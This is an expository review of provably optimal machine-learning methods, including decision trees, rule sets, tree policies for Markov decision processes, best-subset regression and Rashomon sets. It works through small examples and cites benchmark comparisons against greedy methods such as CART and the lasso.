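The pseudocode finishes one branch before it starts the next. Branches, a solver from 2025, instead uses a best-first search called AO\*, which Upadhya and Cohen (2026) describe in *Literati*. The search keeps an optimistic estimate of the objective value for every group it has reached. It follows the tree with the lowest estimate down to an unexplored group, tries the possible splits there, and updates the estimates all the way back to the top. When the tree with the lowest estimate has no unexplored groups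 left, it is optimal, because no estimate was ever too high. For the same reason, the estimate at the top is a valid lower bound throughout the search.

### Asking a logic solver

A SAT solver takes a list of conditions on true-or-false variables and either finds values that satisfy them all or proves that none exist. To use one for learning, researchers encode a yes/no question such as "Is there a tree with at most three leaves that classifies every record correctly?" For the eight records, the solver proves that no such tree exists but finds one with four leaves, which proves that four is the minimum.

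Ignatiev and colleagues trace the first such encoding for trees to 2009 and report that an improved version from 2018 was orders of magnitude smaller. Janota and Morgado (2026), in *SAT-based Encodings for Optimal Decision Trees with Explicit Paths*, describe a method from 2020 that encodes whole paths instead of separate branching points, which makes it easy to limit depth as well as size. They could solve more problems by minimising the depth first and then the number of nodes. This finds the smallest of the shallowest trees, though a deeper tree might have fewer nodes.

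Requiring zero errors suits hospital data poorly, because no tree can correctly classify two patients who have the same recorded features but different outcomes. MaxSAT relaxes this requirement by separating hard constraints, which must hold, from soft ones, which can be broken for a penalty. The constraints that make the answer a valid model are hard, while "this record is classified correctly" can be soft. Ignatiev and colleagues describe learning rule lists this way, with a fixed trade-off between errors and the number of conditions in the list.

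These encodings scale less well with the number of records than dynamic programming does, so researchers often train on a sample of a large data set. The solver then proves optimality only for that sample.

### Rule sets and column generation

A rule can require each feature to be 1, require it to be 0 or ignore it. That allows 27 rules for the three features in the eight records and about 7 × 10²³ for 50 features, which is too many to give each rule its own variable. Column generation, which Lawless and Dash used for their fair rule sets, starts with a few rules and adds others only if they could improve the solution.

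Column generation alternates between two problems. The first, the master problem, chooses among the rules found so far, and its relaxation may use a fraction of a rule. A typical objective adds the number of recovered patients whom no rule covers, the number of other patients, counted once for each rule that covers them, and a penalty for each rule. With λ = 0.05 per rule and eight records, each rule adds a penalty of 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 errors.

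Solving the master problem also gives a multiplier for each recovered patient, of the kind used to certify a linear program. The multiplier is how much the objective would fall if no rule had to cover that patient. The pricing problem is then to find, among all possible rules, one for which the covered patients' multipliers add up to more than the penalty for using the rule. If no such rule exists, adding rules cannot improve the relaxation.

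| Round | Rules available | Objective, in errors | Best new rule | Its value minus its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | 2.4 | b without a | 1.0 |
| 2 | c; b without a | 1.8 | a without b | 1.0 |
| 3 | c; b without a; a without b | 0.8 | None | n/a |

In the first round, the rule "c" misses one recovered patient and wrongly covers one who did not recover. The missed patient has a price of 1. The prices of the other three recovered patients add up to 1.4, the cost of c, and the table assumes that they are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. The rule "b without a" covers the missed patient and the one priced at 0.4, so the prices of its patients total 1.4, while the rule costs only 0.4. After the third round, the master problem uses "b without a" and "a without b" in full and drops c. These two rules form the best possible rule set, even though the master problem only ever contained three of the 27 rules.

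On larger data, the relaxation often selects fractions of rules. The solver then looks for the best whole-number combination of the rules it has generated, and the relaxation provides the lower bound. Together these give an optimality gap, provided that the pricing search has shown that no other rule would improve the relaxation. That search is a hard integer program when there are many features. The objective also only approximates the number of errors, because a patient wrongly covered by two rules counts as two errors.

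CORELS, a solver for rule lists, instead applies branch and bound to a collection of rules prepared in advance.

### How far the methods reach

Most dynamic-programming solvers accept only yes/no features, so developers turn a feature such as age into a series of questions such as "over 50?" In Tu and Fan's tests, the 10 features of one credit data set became 375, and the 23 features of the FICO loan data became 758. A proof of optimality then covers only the thresholds the developers kept. Zou and colleagues measured the effect on 51 small data sets. At depth two, optimal trees correctly classified an average of 83.18% of training records after the conversion and 84.31% with the original values. At depth four, optimal trees for the converted data averaged 90.79%. Zou and colleagues' own method averaged 92.26% with the original values, although it does not prove optimality at that depth.

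Tu and Fan ran STreeD on five data sets with 10,459 to 786,363 records and 230 to 758 yes/no features, and allowed ten minutes for each run. They compared it with their own method, Adaptive STreeD, which considers at most 20 features at a time.

| Depth | STreeD, median seconds | Adaptive STreeD, median seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 98 | 13 |
| 4 | 607 (time limit) | 18 |
| 5 | No tree found | 42 |
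| 6 | No tree found | 95 |
| 7 | No tree found | 224 |

DL8.5 reached the time limit in 11 of 25 runs at depth three and 23 of 25 at depth four. At greater depths it always reached the limit and returned trees without proofs of optimality.

Adaptive STreeD is faster because it has fewer splits to try and can merge the many records that become identical once most features are removed. With only a and b, the eight records reduce to four pairs. Merging alone loses nothing, and for a fixed set of features it made STreeD up to 121 times faster. A random forest, which combines many trees, picks the first 20 features. After each round, the method keeps the features in its best tree and uses CART to suggest replacements for the rest. The final tree is provably optimal for the features in its round if the solver finished that round, but a better tree might use other features. STreeD also returned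 a tree in 75 cases, and in 60 of them the two training accuracies were within 0.1 percentage points of each other. This is good evidence that restricting the features usually works, although CART may overlook features that matter only in combination.

The linear program in *An Exact Junction-Tree Extended Formulation for Optimal Classification Trees* keeps the full guarantee of optimality. It proved optimality in 85 of 88 combinations of data set, depth and penalty, compared with 77 for STreeD, and was about 22 times faster on the cases both solved. The remaining difficulty was at depth five, where proving that no better tree existed was harder than finding a good one.

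Other solvers work on continuous features directly. They can skip many thresholds because moving a threshold past one person changes the lowest possible number of errors by at most one. Suppose the best tree so far makes 40 errors and the best tree that splits at age 50 makes 55. Any threshold within 15 people of age 50 then gives at least 40 errors, so the solver can ignore it. *Anytime Optimal Decision Tree Learning with Continuous Features* (Kiossou, Schaus and Nijssen, 2026) reports that Quant-BnB (2022) can prove optimality up to depth three, and ConTree (2025) up to depth four on medium-sized data.

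ConTree can do badly if it has to stop early, because it optimises the left side of a tree before it starts on the right. On the "bean" data set, with a depth limit of six and a time limit of ten minutes, its tree classified 58% of test records correctly. C4.5, a greedy method similar to CART, got 90%. Kiossou and colleagues' alternative, CA-ConTree, got 91%. It starts with the greedy tree and then tries trees that depart from the greedy choices once, twice and so on. Given enough time, CA-ConTree also proves optimality, but ConTree remains the better choice for someone who mainly wants a proof for a shallow tree.

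SPLIT, also from 2025, optimises only the upper levels of a tree and completes the lower ones greedily. Zou and colleagues' method, MHABR, relies more heavily on greedy search. For each candidate first split, it grows a CART tree on both sides and adds up their errors. It keeps the split with the lowest total, then repeats the process one level down. This solves the eight-record example, because CART finds the split on b once the tree has split on a. It could still miss a pattern that needs three features at once.

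MHABR can grow trees on far more data than the exact methods. A version that works on samples of the records built a tree of depth eight from 60.8 million records with 8 features in 2.2 hours. Another data set, with 11 million records and 28 features, took almost 22 hours. The number of distinct values in a feature can affect the running time more than the number of records. At the same depth, one data set of 43,500 records took 30 seconds and another of 17,898 took 56 minutes. On the small data sets for which Quant-BnB could find the optimum at depth three, MHABR's training accuracy was about half a percentage point lower on average. However, a tree of depth eight can have 256 leaves, more than most people would read.

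| Method | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| OCT and flow formulations | Proof of optimality, or a gap if the solver stops early |
| Branches | Proof if the search finishes, and a lower bound before that |
| ConTree | Proof, in practice up to about depth four |
| CA-ConTree | A good tree early on, and a proof only if the search finishes |
| STreeD with merged records | Proof for the features it was given |
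| Adaptive STreeD | Neither a proof nor a gap for the full set of features |
| SPLIT | Neither |
| MHABR | Proof at depth two, and neither for deeper trees |

### Trees that choose actions

A tree can also control a system over time. Vos (2025), in *Decision Tree Learning*, gives the example of a thermostat that repeatedly measures a room's temperature and turns the heater on or off. Each action affects the next temperature, so there is no fixed table of correct answers to learn from. The usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

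*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds the best policy that fits in a tree of limited size. Its method, OMDT, is a mixed-integer program in two parts. One describes the process by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The objective is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by its reward.

Suppose each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. The room starts cold, one step of heating warms it, and it then stays warm with the heater off. Heating a cold room has frequency 1, and leaving the heater off in a warm room has frequency 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on, which adds up to 9. A constraint requires the frequency of being warm to equal 0.9 times the total frequency of the steps that lead to a warm room. Here that total is 1 + 9 = 10, and 0.9 × 10 = 9.

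The other part of the program describes the tree, much as OCT does. Each branching point has one test, each state follows the tests to a leaf, and each leaf has one action. A linking constraint sets the frequency of an action in a state to zero whenever the tree chooses a different action there. Without these constraints, the program would be an ordinary linear program for finding the best unrestricted policy.

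Computing the best unrestricted policy and training a small tree to imitate it would be simpler, but the tree that agrees with that policy most often may perform badly. For example, a robot might need to drive forward in nine positions and brake in the tenth, at the top of a staircase. If the tree can have only one leaf, "always drive" matches the ideal policy in nine positions but makes the robot fall down the stairs, while "always brake" matches it in only one but is much safer. OMDT would choose between them by their total reward.

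The program grows with the number of states as well as the size of the tree. *SPOT* (2025) addresses this with policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating the current policy and searching for a better one. *SPOT* uses branch and bound to search for the tree.

OMDT also needs a complete description of the process. Its proof applies only to the room as described, so if someone leaves a window open, a different policy may be better. When nobody has such a description, a method Vos developed can learn by interacting with the environment and improve the tree through gradient updates. The resulting tree is still readable, but there is no proof that no other tree of its size would do better.

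## Does the provably best model predict better?

A proof of optimality covers only the training records, whereas a hospital wants accurate predictions for patients outside those records. Researchers estimate that accuracy by testing the finished model on records they set aside before training. A model that performs better than another on the training records can perform worse on the test records.

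### The worry about searching too hard

A more thorough search can make overfitting worse, because it examines more candidates and some of them will fit the training data by luck. Suppose the outcomes of 20 patients and all their features are coin flips. Any one feature has about a 2% chance of matching the outcome in at least 15 patients. Among 100 such features, the chance that at least one does is about 88%. A tree that splits on that feature has at least 75% training accuracy, but it will be right for only half of all new patients. CART also tries every feature at each split, but an exact method compares every combination of splits, which gives it far more chances of a lucky fit.

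The worry that optimal models may overfit goes back at least to 1995, as van der Linden, Vos and colleagues recount in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024). Quinlan and Cameron-Jones published experiments that year on what they called oversearching. Dietterich concluded from them that exhaustive search may find smaller models but is more likely to pick up small patterns that are not real. He recommended greedy methods with a complexity penalty.

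Also in 1995, Murthy and Salzberg generated data from known trees and checked how closely greedy methods recovered them. The longest paths in the greedy trees were about twice as long as those in the true trees, but a typical record still passed through close to the same number of questions as in the true tree. Accuracy barely fell as the true trees grew, as long as the number of records grew in proportion. An exact search seemed to offer little benefit, although nobody then had an exact method fast enough for a direct comparison.

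### The dispute over trees

In 2017 Bertsimas and Dunn reported that their optimal classification trees were 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than CART's on new records, averaged over 53 data sets. They limited both methods to the same depth, at most four. Their solver ran out of time on larger problems, so many of the trees were never proved optimal. Papers on several later exact methods, including GOSDT and MurTree, reported similar gains.

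By contrast, Zharmagambetov and colleagues reported in 2021 that CART often beat exact methods, and they questioned the use of the word "optimal". Sullivan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 and blamed overfitting.

Much of the disagreement came from the depth limits. Zharmagambetov and colleagues let CART grow to a depth of 30, while the results they used for Bertsimas and Dunn's method stopped at depth four. They also ran GOSDT with such a high leaf penalty that its trees averaged no more than 3.4 leaves on any data set. Bertsimas and Dunn had found that CART with a depth limit of ten was about as accurate as their method at depth four. Sullivan and colleagues averaged each method's results over many settings instead of choosing the best setting for each data set, which puts methods that need tuning at a disadvantage.

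It is easy to set a leaf penalty too high by accident. GOSDT's developers tried to obtain trees with at most n leaves by setting the penalty to 1/n. For the eight records and a limit of four leaves, the penalty is 0.25. The perfect four-leaf tree then has an objective of 0 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.00, while a single leaf has 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75. The penalty therefore rules out the four-leaf tree, which the limit should allow.

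### The comparison on 109 data sets

To settle the dispute, van der Linden and colleagues compared CART with the exact solver STreeD on 109 public data sets, each with a yes/no outcome and between 250 and 100,000 records. They asked which objective an exact method should use, how to choose the size of its trees, whether those trees predict better, whether the difference shrinks with more data, and whether exact methods overfit more.

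They converted numeric features to yes/no questions for both methods, so that only the search would differ. They trained on four-fifths of the records and tested on the rest, repeating this until each fifth had been the test set. They chose a tree's size by cross-validation within the training records, which means training trees of each size on part of those records, scoring them on the remainder, and keeping the size that scores best on average. They tuned CART's leaf penalty the same way.

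Exact trees predicted new cases best when the solver minimised errors directly. They did significantly worse when it minimised Gini impurity or entropy, which both measure how mixed a group is, even though the solver found the true minimum. CART, which chooses each split without considering later ones, predicted better when it minimised Gini impurity or entropy than when it minimised errors directly.

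Tuning the size of the exact trees mattered a good deal, but the tuning method hardly affected accuracy. Tuning only the depth was by far the fastest method, and it produced somewhat larger trees than tuning the number of splits.

When optimal trees and CART had the same depth limit, the optimal trees were more accurate by an average of 1.3 points at depth three, 1.6 at depth four and 1.7 at depth five. These differences were statistically significant and close to what Bertsimas and Dunn had claimed. But CART without a depth limit was marginally more accurate than any of the optimal trees, though its trees were about five times as large as the optimal trees limited to depth five.

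Van der Linden and colleagues therefore also averaged each method's test error over every size limit from 1 to 16 leaves. Optimal trees did significantly better on this measure. The advantage is greatest when the tree has to be small, and it disappears once both methods have as many leaves as they can use.

More data did not remove the difference between the methods. On artificial data from trees with eight leaves, both classified every test record correctly once they had enough training data, but CART used 11 leaves on average. With a depth limit, CART's accuracy stopped rising at about 98%. Extra records make a greedy method's choice of split more consistent, but they don't correct it. CART would still split on c first if the eight records became eight million in the same proportions.

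On a real electricity data set, an optimal tree with eight leaves was roughly as accurate as a CART tree with over a hundred when both were trained on 10,000 records. As the number of records grew, CART without a depth limit kept improving, and on the largest data sets its trees reached tens of thousands of nodes. With that much data, someone who doesn't intend to read the tree would probably prefer CART.

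The results on overfitting partly support Dietterich. When van der Linden and colleagues skipped the tuning step, optimal trees of depth three overfitted small samples and did worse than CART with the same depth limit. With tuning, the problem disappeared. They also flipped the outcomes of randomly chosen records in artificial data generated from trees, and tuned optimal trees were more accurate than CART at every level of this noise. Testing each tree size on held-out records protects against overfitting, and a proof of optimality cannot replace that test.

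The evidence is weaker for the original numeric features. On the 92 data sets where an exact method could finish within 24 hours using them, the average gains were 1.2 points at depth three and 1.4 at depth four, but they were not statistically significant. Another experiment used balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight even if one is rare. At depth five, optimal trees were 0.9 points better on average, but CART had the better average rank because the optimal trees were much better on a few data sets and slightly worse on more of them. Some of the researchers also developed STreeD, so an independent replication would be valuable.

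### Ensembles of optimal trees

An ensemble combines the predictions of many trees, and better trees do not necessarily make a better ensemble. Boosting, a common way to build one, trains trees in sequence, gives more weight to the records that earlier trees got wrong, and combines the trees' predictions by weighted vote. AdaBoost, a classic version, sets the weight of each tree's vote only once. Other versions use linear programming to recompute all the weights whenever they add a tree. They rely on column generation, with trees in place of rules.

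In *Boosting Revisited*, Akkerman, Ferry and colleagues (2025) compared boosting with CART's trees and boosting with optimal trees on 20 data sets, using depth limits from one to ten. Switching to optimal trees made the methods that recompute the votes less accurate on nearly all the data sets, but hardly changed AdaBoost's accuracy. Optimal trees helped only in the early rounds, while the ensemble was still small.

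The researchers suspect that optimal trees are too similar to one another. For example, if three trees each misclassify two of ten patients, and no two trees misclassify the same patient, a majority vote gets all ten right. Three copies of a tree that misclassifies only one patient will still get that patient wrong.

This result is a problem for anyone who wants a provably optimal ensemble, because a full proof requires optimal trees. Column generation can prove that no further tree would improve the objective only if it searches for the next tree exactly. The objective may also be a poor guide to accuracy. One early version maximises the smallest margin across all records, where a record's margin is how strongly the vote favours the right answer. Akkerman and colleagues found no direct link between the smallest margin and accuracy on new records.

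Optimising the votes had benefits when the trees came from CART. With single-split trees, one of the researchers' new methods matched the best standard boosting methods while using far fewer trees.

### Best-subset selection and the lasso

Statisticians have had a similar argument about linear regression. Best-subset selection looks for the weights that

minimise the sum of (outcome − prediction)², with at most k nonzero weights

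The lasso replaces the limit with a penalty on the total size of the weights:

minimise the sum of (outcome − prediction)² + c × (sum of the absolute weights)

Here c sets the strength of the penalty. Forward stepwise selection is a greedy alternative that starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the fit.

Choosing 8 features out of 100 gives about 186 billion subsets, and statisticians long believed that best-subset selection was impractical beyond 30 or 40 features. In 2016 Bertsimas, King and Mazumder used mixed-integer programming to solve problems with hundreds and sometimes thousands of features. In their simulations, best-subset selection predicted better than the lasso and forward stepwise selection.

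Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, repeated the simulations with much noisier data. They measured noise by the signal-to-noise ratio, the variance of the predictable part of the outcome divided by the variance of the rest. With a ratio of R, even a perfect model can explain only R/(1 + R) of the variation, which is 20% for a ratio of 0.25, 50% for 1 and 86% for 6.

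Bertsimas, King and Mazumder used signal-to-noise ratios of about 2 to 10. In Hastie and colleagues' experience, a model of noisy observational data rarely explains as much as half of the variation, and a fifth may be more typical. The table shows how predictable the outcome had to be before best-subset selection overtook the lasso in one typical set of their simulations.

| Records | Features | Share of variation a perfect model could explain at the crossover |
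|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | About 55% |
| 500 | 100 | About 30% |
| 50 or 100 | 1,000 | No clear advantage even at 86% |

Forward stepwise selection predicted about as well as best-subset selection throughout. It had done badly in the 2016 simulations because its users chose the number of features with a formula instead of validation data. This uneven tuning favoured the exact method, whereas uneven tuning in the disputed tree comparisons often put exact methods at a disadvantage.

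One weakness of the comparison is that Hastie and colleagues gave the solver only three minutes for each subset size. With 100 features, it proved optimality for an average of about 18 of the 50 subset sizes, and with 1,000 features for fewer than 2. More time might have helped best-subset selection in the largest problems with little noise, but with 100 features it probably would not have changed the predictions much. Mazumder told them that the solver often finds the best subset within three minutes and then usually needs more than an hour to prove that no other subset is better.

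### Why smaller weights can predict better

The lasso's shrinkage of its weights helps when the data are noisy. Suppose a feature's true weight is w, and estimates from different samples scatter around w with variance v. If we multiply the estimate by a factor s between 0 and 1, its expected squared error is

(1 − s)² × w² + s² × v

The first part is the error from shrinking a weight estimate that was right on average, and the second is the error from noise. With w = 1 and v = 1, the unshrunk estimate has an expected squared error of 1, and halving the estimate reduces this to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With much less noise, at v = 0.01, halving the estimate raises the error from 0.01 to about 0.25.

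Shrinking the weights is more valuable when features have been selected. Best-subset selection keeps the features that appear to matter most in the training data. Some appear to matter only by chance, and their weights tend to be too large. The chosen subset can also change abruptly after a small change in the outcomes, whereas the lasso's predictions change gradually.

However, the lasso's most accurate models contained many more features than those from best-subset selection. Strong penalties distort the weights of the features that remain, so tuning for accuracy favours a weaker penalty, which keeps more features. A doctor who needs a five-line score gains little from the accuracy of a 30-line model.

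The relaxed lasso avoids much of this problem. It chooses the features with the ordinary lasso, refits their weights without a penalty, and then averages the two sets of weights in a proportion chosen using validation data. For example, if a feature has a lasso weight of 0.6 and a refitted weight of 1.0, an equal mix gives 0.8. In Hastie and colleagues' simulations, the relaxed lasso was at least as accurate as the best other method in nearly all cases. Except in very noisy data, its models were about as short as those from best-subset selection. For a problem with 500 records and 100 features, it computed all its candidate models in less than a hundredth of a second.

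Exact methods can shrink weights too. Vidal and Ferry present a version of best-subset selection that keeps the limit of k features but adds a ridge term, c × (sum of the squared weights), to the squared error. The solver still chooses the features exactly, while the ridge term shrinks their weights. Hastie and colleagues did not include this version in their comparison, so their results do not show how well it predicts on noisy data.

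The ridge term also makes optimality easier to prove. In the usual relaxation, the solver can include a quarter of one feature and half of another, which produces a weak lower bound. A tighter relaxation replaces each squared weight w² with w²/z, where z is the share of the feature included in the model. This changes nothing when z is 1, but when z is 0.25 it makes the ridge term for that feature four times as large. Fractional features therefore add more to the objective, which raises the lower bound.

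### Certifying larger regressions

Exact methods for these problems have improved quickly since Hastie and colleagues' comparison. Much of the recent work covers generalised linear models, which include linear regression and logistic regression (used to predict the probability of a yes/no outcome). *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (2026) describes OKGLM, which took 151 seconds to prove which ten-feature linear regression was best when there were 16,000 features to choose from. The commercial solvers Gurobi and MOSEK could not finish within two hours once there were 8,000 features.

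Those features were only moderately correlated. When features are highly correlated, many subsets fit almost equally well, and the search has to rule out far more of them. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) addresses this with graphics processors (GPUs), which can do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. In branch and bound, each part of the search forces some features into the model and keeps others out. OKGLM examines one part at a time, whereas Liu and Lodi's method sends many to the GPU together. The GPU computes a lower bound and a candidate model for each part, while an ordinary processor keeps track of the search and discards the parts that cannot contain a better model.

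The table compares the two methods on some of the harder problems, with a time limit of three hours.

| Problem | Features available | Features allowed | OKGLM | Liu and Lodi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data, linear | 16,000 | 10 | 229 seconds | 31 seconds |
| Artificial data, logistic | 16,000 | 10 | 7,790 seconds | 101 seconds |
| Artificial data, logistic | 500 | 10 | No proof (gap of 70%) | 4,348 seconds |
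| Santander data, linear | 4,735 | 10 | 3,901 seconds | 52 seconds |
| DOROTHEA data, logistic | 89,989 | 45 | No proof (gap of 0.06%) | 2,198 seconds |

The new method had the most difficulty with the problem that had only 500 features, where it had to examine 3.76 million parts of the search. The artificial data sets had as many records as features, so this one had only 500 records, which probably left many subsets of features too close to separate easily. The number of features alone is therefore a poor guide to how long a proof will take. Batches are also not always faster. With only five features allowed on the DOROTHEA data, OKGLM finished in 19 seconds and Liu and Lodi's method in 34.

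Vidal and Ferry report that another GPU method from 2026, by Meng and colleagues, handles linear regressions with up to 100,000 features. Liu and Lodi's proofs apply to a chosen ridge term and a chosen limit on the size of each weight, and their speed tests did not measure accuracy on new cases. Their work therefore does not show whether best-subset selection or the lasso predicts better, but it does remove much of the computing time that once counted against exact methods.

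### When a proof is worth its cost

An exact search is a good choice when people need a small tree and have many records with a limited number of meaningful features. In van der Linden and colleagues' tests, trees of depth four were practical for 100,000 records with up to about 250 yes/no features, or a million records with about 150. Within those limits, the search takes minutes at most. A lender that saw the average gain of 1.6 percentage points would make 16 fewer errors per 1,000 applicants.

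A single lender may not be able to confirm such a gain. If a model is 80% accurate, an estimate of its accuracy from 1,000 test records has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The case for an exact method is stronger when the tree must have very few leaves, or when the objective is unusual. Researchers have tried many splitting rules to make greedy trees account for fairness or the costs of different errors, but have not found one that clearly works best. An exact method can optimise the objective directly.

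A heuristic is usually enough when nobody will read the model. CART can grow a large tree much faster than an exact method can, and greedy trees make better members of many ensembles than optimal trees do. For regression on noisy data, the relaxed lasso is a sensible first choice, and it runs fast enough that developers can also try an exact method and compare the two on held-out records.

Stopping the solver early is often reasonable too. On the DOROTHEA data with 45 features allowed, Gurobi had an optimality gap of 0.17% after three hours. Closing such a small gap is unlikely to affect predictions for new cases. In a dispute like the one over a bank's postcodes, closing it would matter only if the two models' losses differed by less than the gap.

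## Many models that are equally good

At λ = 0.05, three different trees reach the lowest possible objective of 0.20 on the eight training records. All three make the same prediction for each record. The table shows their predictions for the two combinations of features that don't appear in the records.

| Tree | a = 1, b = 0, c = 0 | a = 1, b = 1, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Split on a, then on b on both sides | 1 | 0 |
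| Split on b, then on a on both sides | 1 | 0 |
| Split on a, then on b where a = 0 and on c where a = 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two trees apply the same tests in a different order, so they always make the same predictions. The third predicts the opposite for both new cases. A solver can prove any of the three optimal, and which one it returns may depend on a trivial detail such as the order of the columns.

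Suppose the records describe past borrowers, and y = 1 means that the borrower repaid. A new applicant has a = 1, b = 0 and c = 0. A lender that uses the third tree refuses her and can truthfully tell her that the tree is provably optimal, even though another equally optimal tree would have approved her.

*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a study of arbitrariness in machine learning, describes such cases as equally plausible accounts with no evidence to favour one of them. If that is right, the lender owes her at least a reason, other than its score, for using this tree. The lender may have a good one, such as c being easier to verify than b. If it has none, she was refused the loan only because the search happened to return this tree, and it would be fairer to have a person review her case.

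A vote among the tied trees would not settle the matter. She would win by two to one, but only because the same rule appears twice. More generally, as *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) points out, many different combinations of models may also fit the data equally well.

### Rashomon sets and predictive multiplicity

In 2001 Leo Breiman named this situation the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind that score close to the best one. For trees, Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, include every tree with

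objective ≤ (1 + ε) × lowest objective

where ε is the tolerance. On the eight records, an ε of 0.1 puts the threshold at 0.22, and only the three tied trees qualify. An ε of 0.25 adds eight trees with five leaves, if every split has to divide the records that reach it. Six of the eight merely split a group whose members all have the same outcome.

Other researchers measure the tolerance differently. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, add a fixed amount to the lowest loss. Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, use a share of the gap between the best model and one that predicts the most common outcome for everybody. If the best model is wrong for 10% of people and the other for 50%, and there is no penalty for size, a tolerance of 5% allows an error rate of 10.5% when it is a share of the lowest loss,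 15% when it is a fixed amount, and 12% when it is a share of the gap.

Predictive multiplicity occurs when good models disagree about individuals. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) defines it as occurring when at least one model within the tolerance gives a different prediction from the best model for at least one record. The three tied trees form a Rashomon set but have no predictive multiplicity on the training records, because all three classify those records perfectly.

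The more errors two models make, the more their predictions can differ. Two models give different yes/no predictions for a person only if one of them is wrong, so the share of people for whom their predictions differ cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. If the best model is wrong for 10% of people and another is wrong for 11%, their predictions can differ for up to 21%.

Marx, Calmon and Ustun measured how much good models disagree in practice in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019). Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if developers replaced their model with another good one. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction at least one good model would change. *Collaborative Filtering under Model Uncertainty* (2020) reports their results for the COMPAS data, where a model with 1% less accuracy could change over 17% of predictions, and 44%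 of predictions depended on the choice of model.

This uncertainty can affect some groups more than others. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the two measures to risk estimates. For predictions of rearrest, ambiguity was 39% for African Americans, 49% for Caucasians and 98% for Hispanics. The results also changed considerably depending on which performance metric defined a good model.

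### Listing every good tree

Xin and colleagues introduced TreeFARMS, the first method to list the whole Rashomon set of small decision trees. It runs GOSDT once to find the lowest objective, then searches again, discarding a group of trees only if the lower bound on their objective is above the Rashomon threshold.

It saves memory by storing subtrees instead of whole trees. Suppose ε is 0.25 and the first split on the eight records is on a. The a = 0 side has one subtree that adds 0.10 to the objective and two that add 0.15, while the a = 1 side has two that add 0.10. These combine into 1 × 2 = 2 trees with an objective of 0.20 and 2 × 2 = 4 trees with an objective of 0.25. The saving is small here, but a thousand subtrees on each side can make a million trees. *ArborEnum* (2026), which handles continuous features, uses such counts to retrieve, say, the 5,000th tree with a given objective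 without building the ones before it.

Rashomon sets can be enormous. With λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, Xin and colleagues found about 100 million trees for the Monk 2 data in 46 seconds. In the same time, a Bayesian method that samples trees found 488 distinct ones. For the COMPAS data, with a lower leaf penalty and a tolerance of 15%, the set had about a trillion trees, too many to fit in memory. TreeFARMS can draw random samples from a set of that size.

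Users rarely know in advance which tolerance will give them a manageable number of trees. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by listing trees from best to worst. Its method, SORTD, ranks the subtrees on each side of a split by objective value, lowest first. If the left side's subtrees have values of 0.10 and 0.40 and the right side's have 0.10 and 0.32, the best tree combines the two lowest, for a total of 0.20. The next best replaces the right subtree, for a total of 0.42, because replacing the left one would give 0.50. A user can ask for the best 1,000 trees, or stop the search at any time and keep the best ones found so far. A short list may be enough for some purposes, since on 26 of 29 data sets the five most important features across the best 100 trees closely matched those across the best 10,000.

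In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) accept that they may miss some trees in exchange for speed. For each possible split, PRAXIS quickly builds one good subtree on each side. If their combined objective value exceeds the threshold, it drops the split. Otherwise it searches one side for subtrees, with a limit equal to the threshold minus the objective value of the quick subtree on the other side. When it finds a subtree with a lower objective value on either side, it raises the limit for the other side and searches again.

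The table gives run times for trees of depth five or less, with λ = 0.02 and ε = 0.03. Each method had up to 90 hours and 200 gigabytes of memory.

| Data set | Records | Yes/no features | TreeFARMS | SORTD | PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 4,966 | 44 | 65 seconds | 7 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| Diabetes | 253,680 | 33 | 9 minutes | 11 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
| Credit | 30,000 | 225 | Did not finish | 18 hours | 26 seconds |
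| Churn | 5,000 | 472 | Did not finish | 34 hours | 35 seconds |
| Higgs | 11,000,000 | 84 | Did not finish | Did not finish | 40 minutes |

Every tree that PRAXIS returns meets the threshold. On each of 22 data sets where an exact method supplied the full list of such trees, PRAXIS found at least 98% of them on average. Nobody has the full list for the Higgs data, so the share it found there is unknown. PRAXIS drops a split when the quickly built subtrees below it are poor, so it is most likely to miss trees whose early splits help only several levels further down.

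### Bounding a property without a list

Someone who wants to know how unfair a good model can be needs only the two extremes of the Rashomon set. Langlade and colleagues find them by solving two kinds of integer program. The first finds the lowest possible error rate, and the second turns error into a constraint:

minimise (positive rate in group 1) − (positive rate in group 2)

subject to: error rate ≤ lowest error rate + tolerance, and at most α nonzero coefficients

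Maximising the same difference gives the other extreme. If the solver finishes both searches, the difference for every model in the set lies between these two values, even if the set contains trillions of models.

For scoring systems, Langlade and colleagues adapted SLIM, which needed one more constraint. SLIM's objective counts errors, so the solver never marks a correct prediction as wrong. In the new problem errors cost nothing until they reach the limit, and the solver could mark correct predictions as wrong to make the gap between the groups look different. The extra constraint is

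M × (1 − error variable) ≥ (score, with its sign flipped for records whose outcome is 0)

When the error variable is 1, the left side is zero, so the score really has to be on the wrong side.

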